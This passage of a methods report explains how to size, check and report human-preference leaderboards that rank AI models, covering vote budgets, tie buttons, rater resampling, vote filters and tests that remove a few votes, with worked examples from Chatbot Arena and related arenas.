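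Each person cast about 15 votes, so a ρ of 0.05 would make two million votes equivalent to about 1.2 million independent ones. The 282 prompts limit precision more. On fit to the prompt, the winner, Flux.1, scored 27.36 against 26.76 for DALL-E 3, so it should win 50.6% of votes between them. With about 117,000 votes on that pair for this question, the margin of error is only 0.3 points, so the lead looks real. But if Flux.1's share varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for a new set of prompts would be about 1.8 points, which is larger than the lead.

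After the study ended, the researchers found that an error had spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts. They estimated that this affected about 1.5% of comparisons and considered the effect on the results negligible. But Stable Diffusion took part in half of all comparisons, so the error affected about 6.7% of its comparisons and 3.4% of the total. That could matter for overall preference, where Stable Diffusion came last. Its score implies that it won 48% of votes against MidJourney, the next model up, but if it lost every vote on the spoiled prompts, it won about 51% on the rest. Collecting more votes would only have measured more precisely how much people disliked the broken images.

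### Filters that arenas publish

TTS Arena, a public site that compares synthetic voices, describes its rules in unusual detail in *Voting*. Visitors must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of both clips before they can vote. The site scores each vote for suspicious timing, patterns and network signals. It records high-risk votes but leaves them out of the ranking, and it later searches for groups of accounts that favor the same model.

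Visitors may type their own text, but votes on it don't count either. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the leaderboard uses only votes on unchanged sentences from the site's random pool, and only the first time a sentence is used. This prevents volunteers from choosing prompts that suit a favorite model. It also means the site's owners decide what the models must say, so the ranking is only as representative as their pool. Chatbot Arena instead accepted visitors' own prompts. Zhao and colleagues note that, as of 2024, it limited daily votes from each network address and thinned out the most frequently repeated prompts. The daily limit roughly caps how many votes one person can cast.

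Listening requirements vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* requires voters to hear at least three seconds of each clip, while Broukhim's listeners had to play each answer to the end. Three seconds may be enough to judge how natural a voice sounds, but not to notice a mispronounced word near the end.

Filters can add bias if they remove people with unusual tastes along with cheats. Readers can judge this if the site publishes how many votes each filter removes and the ranking computed without that filter.

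### The volunteer who doesn't care

Arenas usually hide the models' names until after the vote, so a visitor who only wants to know which models wrote the answers still has to vote. A tie button gives that visitor a fairly harmless option, because a tie adds nothing to either model's lead in votes. Without one, the visitor has to vote for one of the models to see the names.

Suppose 800 attentive visitors prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, and another 200 don't care. If those 200 skip the vote, A wins with 60% and leads by 70 Elo points. If they click at random, A's share falls to 58% and its lead to 56 points. If they all choose the longer answer and B's is longer, B wins with 52%.

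A skip button can achieve this only if skipping is as easy as voting and also reveals the models' names. Attentive people who see no difference will use the button too, and the site then loses any faint preference they might have expressed. An optional question after each skip could separate "I see no difference" from "I'd rather not judge this one".

An earlier version of TTS Arena contained the instruction "If there's a tie, click Skip". The current rules include "One choice, no skips" but no explanation for the change. Volunteers can still close the page, which amounts to an unrecorded skip. Paid raters may lose their payment if they leave, so a page with only two buttons probably collects more guesses from them than from volunteers.

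How many people need a tie option depends heavily on the question. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie 10% of the time when they chose an overall winner, but 65% of the time when they compared the same models on trust, ethics and safety. Without a tie button, roughly two thirds of the votes on the second question would have come from people with no preference.

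## How many votes are needed and how to test the ranking

A study that collects too few votes can't separate two similar models, even with attentive raters and a well-chosen question. The number of votes needed depends mainly on the preference margin.

### A budget for one pair

When two models are evenly matched, chance typically moves a model's share of n votes away from one half by 1/(2√n), the standard error. The usual 5% test requires a share at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that mark nine times out of ten, a study needs a true margin another 1.28 standard errors larger, because 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its center. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

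δ = 3.24 / (2√n)

n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This is the budget rule in Lee's paper. It counts decisive votes, so a study with a tie button needs more votes in total.

| Margin δ | Lead in Elo points | Decisive votes | All votes, if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 263 | 351 |
| 0.06 | 42 | 731 | 974 |
| 0.04 | 28 | 1,644 | 2,192 |

Leaving out the tie button can lower or raise the number of raters needed. In the earlier example, with 36% for A, 24% for B and 40% undecided, a study with a tie button needs about 440 raters to collect 263 decisive votes. Under forced choice, the study needs only 263 raters if the undecided favor A as strongly as the others do, but 731 if the undecided choose at random. A team rarely knows in advance how undecided raters will vote, so it should plan for random choices.

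The rule also assumes independent votes and a single comparison. If each person votes many times, the team should multiply the required number of votes by the design effect. A study of ten models has 45 pairs, and if all ten models were equal, about two pairs would still pass the 5% test by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 45, which roughly doubles the votes needed for each pair.

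Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But the 95% interval for that share is about 42% to 70%, so the true margin could be zero, or it could be 0.20, which takes 66 votes to detect. A pilot this small can reveal a very large difference, but for smaller ones it is safer to decide what margin would matter in practice and collect enough votes to detect it.

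### How often models are this close

Lee looked for margins of 0.10 or less in votes from Chatbot Arena, Pick-a-Pic (where raters compare generated images), and BigCodeArena (where raters can run the code that models write).

| Votes | Comparisons | Margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among these | Votes needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 6 (17.6%) | 0.072 | 507 |
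| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 710 (14.2%) | 0.045 | 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 27 (41%) | 0.049 | 1,100 |

The last column shows the budget rule applied to the median margins. Lee's own figures for the second and third rows are about a quarter higher.

These percentages are rough. With only 34 pairs, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena runs from about 8% to 34%. Each Pick-a-Pic comparison covers one prompt and one pair of models, and some have only ten votes. Ten coin flips produce an apparent margin above 0.10 about a third of the time. BigCodeArena also includes comparisons with as few as ten votes. Its ten models should form 45 pairs, but the paper counts 66 and doesn't explain why.

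The leading models are much closer now. On Arena's text ranking of November 2026, every pair in the top fifteen had an expected margin below 0.05.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

Suppose half the prompts in a study are so easy that both models answer equally well, and A's answer wins 70% of the time on the other half. Under forced choice, raters guess on the easy prompts, so A wins 60% overall and the study needs 263 votes. With a tie button, raters would call ties on the easy prompts, and the study would need 66 decisive votes, or about 132 in total. Dropping the easy prompts beforehand cuts the total to 66 in either format. Curating prompts therefore helps most when there is no tie button, because it removes the guesses that would dilute A's margin.

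The price is a narrower claim. A's 70% describes hard prompts, and someone whose requests are half easy would notice a difference less often.

Lee's evidence for curation comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, designed to separate models on skills such as math, reasoning and writing. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. That ratio probably overstates the difference because nearly every Arena prompt appeared only once per pair. Each such prompt had a win rate of either 0 or 100%, so ordinary disagreement between raters counted as variation between prompts. Adding the variation within prompts for both datasets reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

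The other results are mixed. In samples of 50 votes per pair, the median test statistic was 6.6 on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena, but the two sets contained different pairs of models. In another of Lee's comparisons, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321). The argument for removing uninformative prompts is sound, but these data don't show how many votes removing them saves.

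Searching for informative prompts during the study seems to help little. Lee tested this by replaying existing votes as if a team had first collected a few votes on each type of prompt and then concentrated on the types with the largest margins. This did not help on Arena, where the differences were spread across many types. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%.

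### When a study finds no difference

A study with 500 votes has only a 43% chance of detecting a true margin of 0.04. If it finds no difference, the models may be equal, or the study may have been too small. Lee recommends publishing the smallest margin a study could reliably detect, which is 1.62/√n for n votes. For UI-Bench's average of 91 votes per pair, that margin is 0.17, so its direct votes could reliably separate two tools only if one won at least 67% of them.

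Showing that two models are practically equal requires a different test. The team first chooses a margin, Δ, that is too small to matter, then checks whether the whole interval around the observed margin, usually a 90% interval, falls between −Δ and +Δ. If the models are truly equal, the test needs about 2.7/Δ² votes to have a 90% chance of showing that they are practically equal. Ruling out margins of 0.05 or more therefore takes about 1,080 votes, nearly the same number as detecting a margin of 0.05.

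Under forced choice, even convincing evidence of an even split may hide two equally large camps with strong opposing preferences. A tie button helps reveal them, since indifferent raters should produce many ties and divided raters few.

### The top of a current leaderboard

For close models, the number of direct decisive votes needed under the budget rule is about 1.27 million divided by the square of the Elo gap. The table applies this formula to Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, with one row from its separate ranking for software and IT prompts.

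| Places compared | Gap in Elo points | Expected share | Direct decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 15 | 52.2% | 5,700 |
| First and second | 7 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| Sixth and tenth | 3 | 50.4% | 141,000 |
| First and second, software and IT | 1 | 50.1% | 1.3 million |

Most of a model's votes come from matchups with other opponents, and these also help compare two models, but less efficiently. If the two models never met and each faced only well-measured opponents of similar strength, each would need about twice the number of votes in the table. Establishing the seven-point lead would then take about 52,000 votes per model. In a slightly earlier Arena listing, the leader had only 4,273 votes across all opponents.

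In the same listing, the leader was rated 1526 ± 10, and the Meta model then in third place was rated 1511 ± 6. Arena expresses this uncertainty as a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its interval. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its interval. The leader's spread was first to third because the third model's interval just overlapped the leader's.

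As with UI-Bench, overlapping intervals do not rule out a reliable lead. The two ratings have standard errors of about 5.1 and 3.1 points, so the lead has a standard error of about 6.0 if the errors are independent. The 95% interval for the 15-point lead then runs from about 3 to 27 points. This is fairly good evidence that the leader was better than the third model, although a model in first place has usually had some luck.

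### Identical and repeated pairs

Identical and repeated pairs help to detect guessing and shared habits, but a team has to include them before voting begins.

In food tests, most people named a favorite between identical samples even when they could decline. Under forced choice everyone must name one, so votes on identical pairs show how people guess. If the left option gets 60% of votes on identical pairs and 52% on ordinary pairs, then about 20% of the ordinary votes were guesses, because 2 points above an even split is a fifth of 10 points. This assumes that raters guess the same way on both kinds of pair and have no other reason to favor the left.

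With 4,000 ordinary votes, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 5% to 35%, even if the 60% is exact. Reliably detecting a habit of that size takes about 263 identical pairs. A clear excess of votes for one side of identical pairs suggests that undecided raters share a habit.

Entering the same model twice under different names tests the whole procedure, including the scheduling and the formula. If each copy has a margin of error of six points, their ratings should differ by less than about 8.5 points in 95% of tests. A larger gap would suggest that the copies were given different prompts or judged by different voters, or that the published intervals are too narrow. Arena wrote in reply to critics that identical copies of a model had received scores within a reasonable confidence interval.

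Showing a rater the same pair twice, with left and right swapped the second time, tests the rater's consistency. If raters choose the same output in 80% of repeats, at most 40% of the votes can be coin flips, since a coin flip matches the earlier vote half the time. With 200 repeats, the margin of error on the 80% is about 5.5 points. The test fails if consistency is close to 50% even on pairs of clearly unequal quality. If consistency is well below 50%, many raters are choosing a side instead of an output.

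Swapping sides does not reveal every bias. When Arena inserted battles into direct chats, it found that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both this bias and the bias toward the answer on the left in its Bradley-Terry fit. Another team could test for such a bias by showing the same two answers after different earlier turns.

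### Resampling whole raters

A bootstrap that resamples single votes treats them as independent. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* points out that this assumption fails when the same people vote on several prompts. The remedy is to resample raters with all their votes, as in the bootstrap that Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe, and to compute the confidence interval from the difference between two models' ratings in each bootstrap round.

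The team should compare two intervals for the lead, one from resampling raters and one from resampling single votes. If the rater interval is 1.4 times as wide as the vote interval, the design effect is about two. The lead fails the test if the vote interval excludes zero but the rater interval includes it. With only a handful of raters, even the rater interval is unreliable, and the team needs more raters.

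Lee found almost no dependence among votes on the same prompt. This was nearly inevitable because over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair, and it doesn't show whether votes by the same person resemble each other. A team using a fixed list of prompts should also resample the prompts if it wants to make claims about new prompts.

### Refitting with another treatment of ties

Arena publishes its text ranking with and without ties, which shows this test on real data. Dropping ties removed 23 to 26% of the votes involving the top three models. The top eight kept their order, and the model in eleventh place rose to ninth. The gap between first and hundredth place grew from 87 to 113 points.

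The lead over third place grew only from 15 to 17 points, while the margins of error grew by about a third. Measured in standard errors, the lead fell from 2.5 to 2.2, which makes it slightly less certain but doesn't change the conclusion. An OpenAI model with ties in 31% of its votes rose from 91st to 81st, which is unremarkable because its rank spread already covered both places.

The ranking fails the test if two models swap places when the votes are counted differently and each order looks secure under its own counting method. The study should then report both rankings and the tie rates behind them.

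Researchers cannot run this test on forced-choice votes alone, but they can give a random tenth of the raters a tie button and fit those raters' votes separately. That group will usually be too small for a precise ranking, but its tie rates will show which pairs the other raters are likely to be guessing on most often.

### Comparing halves of the raters

An analyst can test the ranking by splitting the raters at random into two halves, ranking the models separately for each half, and repeating the split many times. If the same model nearly always comes first in both halves, its position does not depend on a few raters.

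The halves will differ somewhat by chance. Each has half the votes, so a model's two ratings can easily differ by twice its margin of error in the full data. A difference of 12 points is unremarkable for a model with a margin of six. A high correlation between the two rankings is also weak evidence that the order at the top is reliable. If ratings span several hundred points, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the ten best models are in random order.

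Splits by age, experience or date can reveal more than random splits. If random halves agree but younger and older raters put different models first, the overall ranking depends on the mix of raters and hides a real disagreement. Lee compared margins from the first 50 votes on each Chatbot Arena pair with the final margins and found a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that preferences were fairly stable, although the final margins probably include the first 50 votes, which would raise the correlation.

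### Removing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* tests whether removing a very small set of votes would change the ranking. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. It then removes the votes that most help the higher-ranked model, refits the ratings and checks whether the order has changed. This check confirms every reversal the method reports, although a smaller set might also have worked. The method took under three minutes to run on about 50,000 votes on a personal computer.

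| Data | Total votes or games | Removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Surprising results like these move ratings most. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 93% of the time, a loss lowers its rating in proportion to 0.93, while a tie, counted as half a win, lowers it in proportion to 0.43. A careless vote for the weaker model therefore distorts the rating about twice as much as a careless tie.

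The result mostly shows that the two versions were nearly level. If the second-placed version had about 5,000 votes, the two losses lowered its rating by about 0.3 Elo points. By the budget rule, confirming a lead that small would take more than ten million direct votes. The NBA data support this reading, because removing a tiny fraction of the games changed which team ranked first even though no careless raters were involved.

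The percentage removed also doesn't measure uncertainty. If one model beats another with a win rate of 0.5 + δ, removing a share 2δ of the votes, all from the leader's wins, erases the lead regardless of how many votes there are. With ten million votes and δ = 0.001, removing 0.2% of them would erase a lead that is more than six standard errors from zero.

When the team instead dropped 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The leader in every other dataset stayed first every time. The team also tried ranks based on confidence intervals, which let several models share first place. With these ranks, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

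MT-Bench's ranking was the most stable, and the team thinks this is probably due to its expert raters and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also has only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make the ranking more stable, so the comparison can't show how much the raters or the questions contributed.

For a study of only two models, the test adds nothing to an ordinary significance test. In a larger study, it quickly finds unusual votes with a large influence. The team should read the outputs behind those votes and check for broken pages, misassigned models or raters who failed other checks. It should not delete votes merely because they change the winner. If a handful of valid votes decides first place, the team should report a shared first place.

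### What to report

Readers can judge a ranking only if the study publishes enough detail to repeat these checks.

| What to report | What it lets readers judge |
|---|---|
| The exact question and every button, including skips | Which judgments a vote can hide |
| Wins, losses, ties and rejections for each pair | Whether another treatment of ties changes the order |
| The number of raters and how many votes each cast | How much independent information the votes contain |
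| How the study chose pairs, sides and the order of trials | Whether position or fatigue favored some models |
| Every exclusion rule, with the ranking before and after | Whether the filters decided the result |
| Intervals for the differences between models, from resampling raters | Which leads are secure |

A forced-choice study has no tie rate of its own, so researchers should report the rate from a comparison group that had a tie button, or state that the number of guessed votes is unknown.

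Publishing the votes themselves is better still. LMArena has released the code that computes its rankings, with a short example that applies it to a public dataset of its votes. If a dataset also includes a random ID for each rater, outsiders can also resample the raters and compare the rankings produced by two halves of them.
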